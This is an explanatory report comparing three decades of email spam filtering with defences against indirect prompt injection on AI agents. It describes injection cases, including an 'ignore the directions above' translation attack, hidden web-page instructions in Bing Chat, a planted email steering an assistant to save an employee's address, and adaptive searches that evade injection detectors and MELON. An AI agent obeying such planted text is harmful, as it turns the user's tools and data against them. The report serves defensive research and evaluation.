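# What the fight against email spam predicts for defending AI agents against injected instructions

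## How email and AI agents come to act on text from strangers

Email spam is unsolicited mail sent in bulk, usually to advertise something or defraud the reader. Since the 1990s, mail operators have fought it with filters that classify messages by their content, reputation scores for the servers and domains that send mail, and checks on whether a message really comes from the domain in its sender address. None of these ended spam, but together they kept email usable. AI agents now face a similar problem. An agent is an AI model that acts for a user through tools such as email, a browser or a payment system. It reads web pages, messages and files by people the user has never met, and any of those people can include text that gets the agent to act against the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Email offers some thirty years of experience with defences, but how much that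 experience predicts for agents depends on how strangers' text reaches them and what it can make them do.

### One email, from sender to inbox

Mail servers send each other messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. *Email Security*, a Portland State University course page, describes the network at that time as small and trusting, with anyone able to relay mail for anyone. A later edition of the standard, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), divides what a server transports into an envelope and its content, much like paper mail.

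One of Klensin's worked examples shows how an envelope and its content travel. John Q. Public at bar.com writes to Jones at xyz.com. The server at bar.com looks up which machines take mail for xyz.com, gets no answer from the preferred one, and connects to the second choice, foo.com. It introduces itself and issues three commands. MAIL FROM gives the envelope sender, the address to which error reports should go (here JQP@bar.com). RCPT TO gives the recipient. DATA opens the content, which consists of header lines (Date, From, Subject, To) and then the letter itself, and ends with a line containing only a full stop. foo.com replies that it accepts the message, which makes it responsible for delivering it or reporting failure. It then connects to xyz.com, repeats the same envelope, and adds a "Received" line at the top of the content recording where the message came from and when. A relay must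 not change the message in any other way.

Jones sees the From line but never the envelope. The From line is part of the message content, like the greeting and the signature, and the Portland State University page calls it "just text the sender types". Klensin states that there is "no inherent relationship" between the addresses in the envelope and those in the header. A sender can therefore put one address in the envelope for the mail servers and another in the From line for the reader, without owning either. The connection is also weak evidence of who sent the message, because in the example xyz.com receives legitimate mail from bar.com over a connection from foo.com.

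Forwarding further weakens the link between a message's sender address and the machine that delivers it. If Jones's address is an alias, the server replaces it with his real address but keeps the envelope sender, so the last server receives bar.com's mail from a machine that bar.com's owners may not know about. A mailing list keeps the original From line but changes the envelope sender to the address of the list's administrator, who can deal with error reports.

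Email's designers knew that senders could be forged. Klensin conceded that even "fairly casual users" could do it, but he still called efforts to stop people from entering other people's addresses "largely misguided". He argued that such efforts would interfere with legitimate uses, such as sending mail on someone else's behalf, directing replies to a special address, or sending a single message to recipients on many hosts. Having each server authenticate the next would not help much either, since that checks only one step of the message's route. He saw real security only in end-to-end methods such as digital signatures on the message.

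SMTP, the base email protocol, still has no embedded mechanism for authentication, according to Klensin and Murchison (2026) in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*. They also warn that anyone can easily create Received lines, which therefore "do not warrant automatic trust". Operators today check the origin of email with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which were added later, outside SMTP.

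### One agent task, from request to tool call

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, describes the loop that an agent then runs. The agent starts with the user's request and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the company that built or deployed the agent). Some agents also fetch background material from a database, and some write out their reasoning. The model then generates a tool call, which names a tool and gives its parameters, such as a request to open the inbox and return every email since midnight. Ordinary software executes the call. The result goes into the context, which is the text the model works from when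 it generates the next call, and the loop repeats. By the time the agent drafts its first reply, its context contains the operator's instructions, the user's request and a dozen emails from anyone who chose to write to the user.

Developers label these pieces by submitting them as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. The model still receives them as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, which it handles as numbers). Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat template converts the list into this sequence and uses special control tokens to mark the messages. OpenAI's Harmony library does the same for OpenAI's format. Hugging Face says that all models of this type "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not they were trained on conversation. Training teaches a model to respond differently to text between different control tokens,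 but no mechanism compels it to. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to this mixing of inputs. In their account, conventional programs keep separate interfaces for separate inputs, while an agent manages trusted and untrusted text in one memory, where untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

SMTP is lax about verifying who sent a message, but it does separate commands from content. After the DATA command, a server treats each line as part of the message until it reaches a line containing only a full stop. If the message contains the words "RCPT TO", the server will not add a recipient. An agent's context has no equivalent rule for which words are commands, and it doesn't establish who wrote them either.

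OpenAI has published an example of an email that exploits this, most of which would pass for office correspondence. It is written as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, and asks the reader to finalise the role descriptions, check the budget with the finance department, and find the email with an employee's full name and address and save it for future use. Further down, it says that the reader's assistant tool can retrieve material automatically if it processes the email.

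### Who named prompt injection, and what the name covers

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to ignore the directions above and output something else. The next day, Willison (2022) named the trick "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a user's input in one string, so anyone who supplied the input could override the instructions. Within days, strangers on Twitter were using the trick on a recruitment firm's bot that replied to every mention of remote work, and they soon got it to threaten the president.

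In most of these early cases the attacker typed straight into the product. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text where the model is likely to fetch it, without touching the victim's system. The attacker can do this passively, by putting the text on a web page that a search will turn up, or actively, by emailing it to someone whose assistant reads the mail. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read the page on screen. Instructions on the page influenced the model even when the user could not see them. A short injection could also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They argued that an assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass an injection on to the next mailbox, like a computer worm.

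The indirect form resembles spam, and the rest of this report uses "prompt injection" only for that form: third-party text that a model reads and that gets it to do something its user or operator did not ask for. Because the definition depends on the effect, it covers both the theft of bank statements and another of OpenAI's examples, an apartment listing that persuades an agent to recommend it against the user's stated criteria.

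### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name for its likeness to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username. If the visitor types a quotation mark and then a command to delete the user table, the database deletes it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as a command.

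Willison at first hoped for something similar, a model with one slot for instructions and another for data. One variant of GPT-3 already had two such slots, and injections in the data slot still worked on it. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to his original post calling the two-slot solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the current architecture.

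In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called it dangerous to compare the two attacks. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a fix for SQL injection can enforce the separation. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text asking for approval, the model predicts a continuation from all of the text together. Detecting attacks, marking the data and training the model to favour real instructions all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. On this view,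 designers should assume that a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker the agent's tools.

This argument rules out a guarantee that rests on the model alone, but it does not establish how often attacks must succeed. A model with no built-in boundary might still resist nearly all attacks after enough training. David C recommends marking external text because it makes attacks harder, and he says only that there is "a good chance" that no proper remedy will come. A firm boundary can also exist outside the model, in the ordinary code that decides which tool calls to execute.

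David C accepts only part of the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In both attacks a machine takes data for instructions, but the parameterised query, which remedied SQL injection, relied on a mechanism that models lack. He does expect a similar wave of breaches if developers build AI into everything as carelessly as they once did with databases. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when databases had spread through the web faster than protections had. This part of the comparison holds because hurried adoption is present in both cases.

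### What email and agents would have to share

By the same test, a lesson from email spam applies to agents only where agents share the feature that produced it. Four features did the most to shape the fight against spam.

Anyone can send mail to a mail server, and Klensin warned that sites which reject mail too readily endanger the ubiquity that makes email useful. An agent that browses the web or reads a mailbox is just as open to strangers. However, its operator can restrict it to a few known sources and still have a useful product, while most inboxes would lose their usefulness under the same restriction.

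Attackers also adapt in both cases. Spammers reword whatever the filters catch, and injection attacks followed the same pattern almost from the start. Goodside added a warning to his prompt that the text might contain tricks, but the injection still worked. He then wrapped the text in quotation marks as structured data, and Brian Mastenbrook got past that by faking the end of one translation and the start of another.

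Bulk email also costs almost nothing per message, and Greshake and colleagues judged that injection takes less skill, money and knowledge of the model than earlier attacks on machine learning. Even so, OpenAI reported in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt injection to any significant extent.

The fourth feature, the harm done by one failure, seems to differ most between email and agents. Suppose a defence stops 99 attempts in 100. In an inbox, one piece of spam in a hundred gets through and the reader deletes it. Against an agent, someone who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and one success may be enough to lose the bank statements. Attempts with the same wording against the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so the attacker has to vary them to approach that figure. Email failures can also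 do serious harm, above all in phishing, where a message tricks someone into giving up a password or making a payment. But a person still has to act on the phishing message, whereas an agent can read a message and carry out the act in one run.

### Four questions to ask of a message

Defences in both fields come down to four questions about an incoming message.

| Question | In email | For agents |
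|---|---|---|
| Is the content bad? | Spam filters | Detectors of injected instructions |
| Has the source behaved well? | Reputation of servers and domains | Reputation of websites, tools and other agents |
| Is the source who it says it is? | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Signed messages and verified identities |
| What may this message cause? | Largely left to the reader | Limits on tools, data and actions |

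OpenAI's example email shows that answering one of these questions reveals little about the others. A content filter has to distinguish the email's request for an employee's address from the many legitimate requests a personnel department gets. Reputation helps if the sender is new or known to be bad, but it misleads if the attacker has broken into the account of a colleague with a clean record. Proof of origin then misleads too, because the email really does come from the colleague's domain. The last question does not depend on spotting the attack. If no incoming email can cause the agent to send personal data outside the company, the example email cannot extract the address that way, whoever wrote it. Email's designers seldom had to ask this question, since SMTP's work ends when the message reaches the mailbox and a person decides what to do next.

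## Filtering email by its content

Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007. Few people could sort that much mail by hand, so mail operators and email programs began sorting it with content filters.

### Hand-written rules

The simplest content filters use hand-written rules. A programmer reads a lot of spam, finds a recurring feature, such as the greeting "Dear Friend", and writes a test for it. Graham spent six months doing this, and *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that a test for the word "click" alone caught 79.7 per cent of the spam he had collected and only 1.2 per cent of his legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and as he made his rules stricter he got more false positives, meaning legitimate messages that the filter blocked.

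SpamAssassin, a free filter that the Apache Software Foundation maintains, adds up points for each rule a message matches and counts the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default. In a 2013 version of the *SpamAssassin score file*, with all the optional tests switched on, "Dear Friend" adds 2.577 points and a mention of millions of US dollars adds 3.247. Neither is enough alone, but a message with both scores 5.824 and counts as spam. If that message has passed only through servers that the recipient's system trusts, the filter subtracts one point, and the message gets through with a score of 4.824.

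People write these rules, and a program sets the points for each one. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, about 15 volunteers sorted roughly a million of their own messages by hand, ran the rules over them and sent in the results. A simple neural network then searched for the points that produced the fewest false positives and false negatives, with a target of about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages.

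Rules become outdated as spammers change their wording. The 2013 file still contains rules named for "L0AN" and "P1LL", spelled with digits, but their scores are zero, which switches them off. In June 2026 Apache SpamAssassin was still updating its rules continuously, using contributions from developers and mail from volunteers.

### The naive Bayes filter

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) argued for a filter that adjusts itself, because hand-written rules need constant tuning. They also objected that such rules usually give only a yes or no. They wanted a filter to estimate how likely a message is to be junk, because losing a legitimate message is much worse than seeing a piece of junk.

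The filter uses mail that people have already sorted into junk and legitimate messages. It counts how often each word appears in each kind, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a new message is junk from the words it contains. The method is called naive because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail. In practice, words such as "credit" and "card" tend to appear together, but the assumption reduces the calculation to multiplication.

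Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if its probability of being junk was above 99.9 per cent. Blocking a message makes sense when p, the probability that it is junk, times the harm of seeing junk is greater than (1 − p) times the harm of losing a legitimate message. A threshold of p = 0.999 is therefore right if losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as seeing a piece of junk.

In a realistic test, the filter trained on one user's 2,593 messages from the previous year and then ran on the 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and blocked three legitimate ones. Two of those were news stories about hype in the search engine industry. The third was a junk message that someone had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam". Most of its words were the spammer's, and the filter could not take into account why the person had forwarded them.

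Graham's version made the method popular four years later. He started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and gave each word a spam probability. Suppose a word occurs 400 times in the spam and 20 times in the legitimate mail. Graham doubles the 20 to 40 to bias the filter against false positives. The word's rate is then 400/4,000 = 0.10 in spam and 40/4,000 = 0.01 in legitimate mail, and its spam probability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91. He kept these probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave words the filter had never seen a probability of 0.4, which counts them as slightly more likely to be legitimate than spam.

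When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

p = Πpᵢ / (Πpᵢ + Π(1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the spam probability of word i, and Π means multiplying the values for all the words together. The formula treats spam and legitimate mail as equally likely before the filter looks at any words. For example, a message might have only three telling words, scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The first product is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.171, and the second is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.004. So p = 0.171/0.175, or about 0.98, which is over Graham's threshold of 0.9.

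*Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports that in one month Graham's filter missed four of about 1,750 spam messages and marked three legitimate messages as spam. Over a longer period he counted five such false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, a rate of 0.06 per cent, but he didn't trust that rate because the sample was so small. These figures come from a single filter trained on Graham's own mail, and he thought everyone's filter should be trained on their own mail.

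SpamAssassin added a Bayesian filter and treats its result as one more rule with points. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* notes that a message the filter rates as almost certain spam can earn fewer points for that rating than a message with a lower one. Almost certain spam usually triggers other rules too, so the program that sets the points can get it over the spam threshold without relying on the Bayesian result, which reduces false positives.

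### Padding a message with good words

Spammers can also get past the formula by adding innocent words. Suppose the sender of the three-word message keeps the whole sales pitch and adds three innocent words, each scored 0.05. The first product falls to about 0.00002 and the second to about 0.0034, so p drops from 0.98 to 0.006.

This happens because a word scored 0.95 multiplies the odds of spam by 19, and a word scored 0.05 divides them by 19, so each innocent word cancels one incriminating word. In this example, one innocent word would have been enough, since it lowers p to 0.69.

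Graham scored each email on only the fifteen words that most strongly indicated spam or real mail, partly to stop spammers from diluting their pitch with random text. The limit doesn't help if the added words are among those fifteen. One spam message got past his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", which were common in his real mail, and "morris", the name of a friend. Together they outweighed "guarantee" and "prices", which indicated spam. Those five words would have been neutral in most people's filters. Graham hoped that personal filters would protect people because spammers wouldn't know which words to use.

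*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) tested how easily a spammer could find good words for a filter that many people share. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also gives each word a weight but fits all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail. They then measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

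Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Adding common English words helped a message get past the filter, but it usually took about a thousand or more. A spammer with no access to the filter did best with words that were common in ordinary writing, such as news articles, but rare in a public archive of spam.

A spammer who can send test messages and see which ones get blocked can do much better. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The spammer changes the accepted message one word at a time, making it more like the blocked one, until the filter blocks it too. This message only just counts as spam. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it, one at a time, and any word that gets the message accepted is a good word. With more tests, the spammer can also find which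 good words carry the most weight.

| How the spammer finds the words | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public texts, with no tests | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083 test messages) | 20 (4,262 test messages) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982 test messages) | 9 (68,987 test messages) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two before the attack, missing 31 per cent less spam. But it put very heavy weights on some words, so it was easier to beat once the spammer could test it. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist an attack.

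Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in plausible paragraphs copied from the web. A filter could also give random answers near the threshold, but the spammer can send more tests and average out the randomness. Padding spam with the best words had reduced the amount that naive Bayes blocked by 87 per cent and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99 per cent. After retraining on mail that included padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. However, the attacks in this test used the same word lists as the retraining data, so the result shows recovery from a known list. For a new list, Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that filters would retrain faster than spammers could find words.

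Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tried to remove the weakness with a filter that splits a message into segments and treats the whole message as spam if any segment looks like spam. Innocent words in one segment then can't make up for a sales pitch in another.

### Disguised words and pictures of text

Spammers also disguised words that would identify their messages as spam. They wrote "vi@gra", or put an invisible HTML comment in the middle of "free" so that the word looked normal to the reader but reached the filter in fragments. Graham expected misspellings to backfire because honest people sometimes use the correct word but hardly ever the disguised one. A filter that trains on new spam therefore soon gives the disguised word a higher spam probability than the correct one.

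Detecting a disguise works best when it has few variants. In 2003, 5 per cent of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced letters with their HTML character codes. The trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 spammers had dropped it. Over the same period, the share that broke up words with comments and other tags rose from 7 to 15 per cent, because spammers could do this in many ways.

Image spam showed its pitch as a picture of the words and included some random, harmless text for the filter to read. Software for reading text in images was too slow to run on mail servers at the time. Providers instead compared the pictures with known spam, so spammers varied each copy slightly or cut the picture into pieces that the email program put back together.

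The hardest spam to filter reads like ordinary email, so the spammer has no need to disguise its words. In one of the four messages that Graham's filter missed, the sender claimed to have finally finished their homepage and asked him to take a look, but the link led to an advertisement for a porn site. Graham called this the "spam-of-the-future", since a filter can find no sign of spam in a message if the text is neutral, the link is new and the headers look normal. A filter can follow the link and examine the page, but that means relying on content outside the message. Graham's main comfort was that such a bland pitch would attract few customers.

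### Filtering as a game

Padding and disguised words are adaptive attacks, meaning the attacker revises them in response to the defence. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that this differs from ordinary drift in language, because the filter causes the change. It describes the process as a game between the Classifier and the Adversary.

The Adversary gains points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for each change it makes to a message. For every message that the filter would block, the Adversary looks for the changes that would get it accepted at the smallest loss of points. It makes those changes only if the loss is smaller than the gain. In one experiment, the Adversary lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for a successful message, so it could add up to 20 words.

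The Classifier can anticipate this. When a message looks innocent, it asks which spam messages the Adversary would have turned into exactly this one, and adds up the probabilities of those originals. If x′ is the message received and A(x) is what the Adversary makes of an original spam message x, the calculation is:

P(x′ after tampering | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

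If this total is high enough, the Classifier blocks the message even though its words look innocent.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 after the Adversary added its words. The filter built to account for the Adversary missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the Adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the other missed 164.

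The good results depend on strong assumptions: each side knows the other's costs, and the Adversary knows the original filter exactly but doesn't know that the Classifier is anticipating its moves. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions about the Adversary unrealistic.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take repeated turns, with the Adversary adding words in each round. Once the Adversary had used a set of good words, they became common in spam, and the retrained filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate email. The Adversary then dropped them, they began to look innocent again, and two rounds later the Adversary was using them again. The filter's performance swung between two levels for as long as the game ran. Even without a final win, the anticipating filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round.

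### Poisoning the training data

Retraining creates its own weakness, because strangers write much of the mail that a filter trains on. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how an attacker could use this against SpamBayes, a popular free filter based partly on Graham's ideas. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, but it also raises the spam scores of those words and starts to block legitimate mail. The attacker hopes that users will turn the filter off, or go through their spam folders and see the advertisements there.

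Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a research collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. They then added 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the training set. Each contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The poisoned filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. When attack messages made up 2 per cent of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined, so a simple limit on length might have stopped this version of the attack.

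A second attack targeted a single expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, including the competitor's name and products. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed only 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's verdict on 60 per cent of the 20 messages tested.

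Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) had already pointed out that false positives rose in data from an earlier poisoning test. The researchers who ran that test proposed treating common words as neutral, since an attacker can easily guess them. Nelson and colleagues instead measured the harm each new message did. Their defence trains small filters with and without the message, and leaves it out of the real training set if it causes too many errors on other mail. In a small trial, this identified every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the attack on a single bid, because the damage appears only when the bid arrives.

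### What kept filters useful

Filters stayed useful despite these attacks largely because email users kept supplying fresh labels. Microsoft's first filter was trained on mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, then ran for many months without an update. Spammers soon learned which words to avoid. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day whether a message they had received was spam or good. Large providers now also collect labels through "report spam" buttons, much like the second delete button Graham proposed in 2002 for marking a message as spam.

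Labeled mail goes out of date quickly. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Spammers adapted to some techniques within a week of their release, even though those techniques had worked well on Hotmail's stored mail. By then, engineers could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour, so the time needed to collect labels mattered more than the time needed for training.

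Large email providers have an advantage in filtering because they can use some users' reports to protect others. If a spammer sends similar messages to ten million people, reports from the first few thousand can protect most of the rest. To avoid this, spammers have to vary the copies while making each one look innocent enough to pass the filter. But spammers also have more reason to defeat a large provider's filter, and anyone can open an account there to test messages against it. Other people's reports give little protection against a message written for one person, because nobody else receives it.

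Users also had to be able to trust the filter. Most people would rather see several spam messages than lose one real one, so providers block only messages that are almost certainly spam and accept that more spam will get through. Graham noticed that a better filter makes each false positive more dangerous, because people stop checking what it has caught. They then also stop correcting these errors. They can see spam that reaches the inbox, but they may never discover a legitimate message in the spam folder.

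### What a catch rate leaves out

Google said in October 2023 that Gmail stops more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. By those figures, up to about 15 million unwanted messages a day could still reach an inbox.

The catch rate doesn't measure how much legitimate mail Gmail blocks, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. It also reflects the whole system, including checks on the sender's reputation and identity, not just the content filter. And Google can count a missed message only if someone reports it or a later check finds it.

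A catch rate also depends on how much crude spam there is. Suppose a filter stops 990 of 1,000 spam messages, or 99 per cent. If spammers send another 9,000 crude messages and the filter stops them all, the rate rises to 99.9 per cent, but the same ten messages still reach the inbox. One of them might be a carefully written phishing message that costs someone their savings, yet missing it lowers the rate no more than missing an advertisement for watches.

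Content filters blocked most spam, and for most people that was enough. A spammer who found the right words could still get through until the filter was updated, and those updates depended on people recognising the missed messages as spam and reporting them. An agent that obeys an injected instruction has failed to recognise it and so won't report it, which means a filter for agents needs another source of labelled examples.

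## Filtering out injected instructions

One way to protect an agent is to check every email, web page and tool result for injected instructions before the agent acts on it, much as a spam filter checks incoming mail. Companies and universities have released several such detectors, some free to download. They stop many crude attacks. But when researchers let attackers revise their text and try again, the attackers usually got past the detectors, and the detectors that stopped the most revised attacks also blocked a lot of legitimate text.

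### How detectors work

Many detectors are small classifiers. A developer takes a BERT-family language model, which is tiny compared with the models that run agents (Meta's PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters), and trains it on ordinary prompts and known attacks. Before the agent reads a web page returned by a tool, the classifier estimates the probability that the page contains an attack. If the probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5, the agent's software withholds the page or stops the task. The page is the classifier's only input, so it can't take the user's request into account.

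Developers can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge by asking it whether a text contains an attack. This takes no training, and the developer can describe the setting to the judge. For example, a judge for an email assistant can look for attempts to get the assistant to send mail. Judges cost more to run than small classifiers. They are also language models, so an attacker can try to write text that misleads both the judge and the agent.

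Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, describe a model that edits outside text instead of blocking it. DataFilter receives the user's request and the outside text, and returns the text with any injected instructions removed for the agent's main model to use. To train it, they took 19,000 ordinary requests that each came with accompanying text, and planted an instruction from a different request somewhere in that text. DataFilter learned to reproduce the text without the planted instruction. The training set also included every text with nothing planted in it, to teach the model to leave clean text alone.

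DataFilter needs the user's request because legitimate text often contains instructions. An early version that ran without the request stopped every attack in one set of tests, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction. The same tests include a harmless email listing the week's tasks, and an agent may need that email intact.

### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Developers had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked twelve published defences with text they revised for each one. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences guard against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Four are stand-alone detectors of injected instructions: PromptGuard, PIGuard, a detector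 from Protect AI, and Google's Model Armor.

For the detectors, Nasr and colleagues used an automated search in AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent handles email, messages and travel bookings. A language model proposes several versions of an injection. Software plants each version in the simulated office, runs the agent, and records what the agent did and how the detector scored the text. Another model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, and the most promising versions go back to the first model as material for the next round. The search stops after 800 attempts. These were the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

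| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts before a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard barely interfered with the agent's work or with the attacks. PIGuard blocked the fixed attack completely and did best against the search, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Tightening the other detectors would also block more attacks and disrupt more ordinary tasks. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful and presented the attacker's action as a routine step under company policy, so a detector that flagged all such text would also flag real company policies.

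Nasr and colleagues also tested MELON, a detector that acts after the agent has proposed a tool call. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the outside text. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search beat MELON in 76 per cent of scenarios without information about how MELON works. When given a full description, the search found injections that had no effect when the model was only summarising, so the two runs no longer matched and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

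The same team held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they revised their text. Every challenge was beaten at least once. Contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The contestants as a group succeeded in all of them, and the search succeeded in 69 per cent. Single attempts usually failed, though. With the Protect AI detector, the share of submissions that worked ranged from 32.5 per cent against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to almost none against GPT-5, which resisted just as well without the detector. The contest therefore shows that a determined group can find a way through, but it is weaker evidence of how likely one attacker is to succeed in a single attempt.

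### A contest with an email assistant

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest that was closer to a real mailbox. Contestants played an attacker who could send one email to a fictional user. The user then asked an AI assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about a project. To succeed, the attacker's email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past the defence, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. On the hardest level, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email. Contestants knew which defence they faced and learned which steps of the attack had worked, but they never saw the assistant's replies.

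In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were unique. The defences included a trained classifier (Microsoft's Prompt Shield), a language model acting as judge, and TaskTracker. TaskTracker compares the internal activity of the assistant's model before and after it reads the emails, looking for signs that the model has switched to a different task. Another defence, spotlighting, marks the outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it, but does no detection.

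In the first round, each of these defences failed against some teams. On the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, 60 per cent of the teams that tried got past Prompt Shield, 53 per cent past spotlighting, 44 per cent past TaskTracker and 32 per cent past the judge. When an email had to get past all of them at once, 17 per cent of teams succeeded. Across all levels, successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions to beat Prompt Shield and 506 to beat the judge. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the judge did better because its prompt described the specific setting of an email assistant.

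Only 0.8 per cent of first-round submissions succeeded, partly because wording that evades a detector tends to be less persuasive to the assistant. When the organisers let the assistant process flagged emails anyway, about 19 per cent made it call its sending tool, compared with 4 per cent of undetected emails. Graham had hoped that spam bland enough to evade filters would also be less persuasive.

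For the second round, the organisers blocked known attacks and close paraphrases, and improved the detectors. The attackers' success rate fell to 0.3 per cent, and nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. That round was shorter and drew a quarter as many submissions, so less effort by attackers may partly explain the improvement. Still, the result suggests that fresh examples can help defenders of agents, as they helped spam filters.

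The organisers also ran all their detectors over the 25,323 first-round emails that had triggered the sending tool. Together the detectors caught 99.8 per cent, with no false positives on a set of invented ordinary emails. About 50 attacks would still have got through. That rate also overstates how well the detectors work, because contestants had written most of these emails to beat one defence at a time.

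Some public classifiers flagged far too many legitimate messages in ordinary email, so the organisers left them out and set the rest to keep false positives below 5 per cent. Even 5 per cent is a lot for an agent, since one task can involve many texts. If a task involves reading ten legitimate texts, the chance that all ten get through at that rate is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so about four tasks in ten would have a false alarm. At SpamAssassin's target of one false positive in 2,500 messages, it would be about one task in 250.

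### Removing the instructions instead of blocking the text

DataFilter partly avoids this problem because it can delete one sentence and keep the rest. In AgentDojo, the strongest fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 42.5 per cent of cases without a defence and in almost none with DataFilter. The agent completed 81.4 per cent of ordinary tasks without a defence, 79.4 per cent with DataFilter and 71.1 per cent with PromptGuard.

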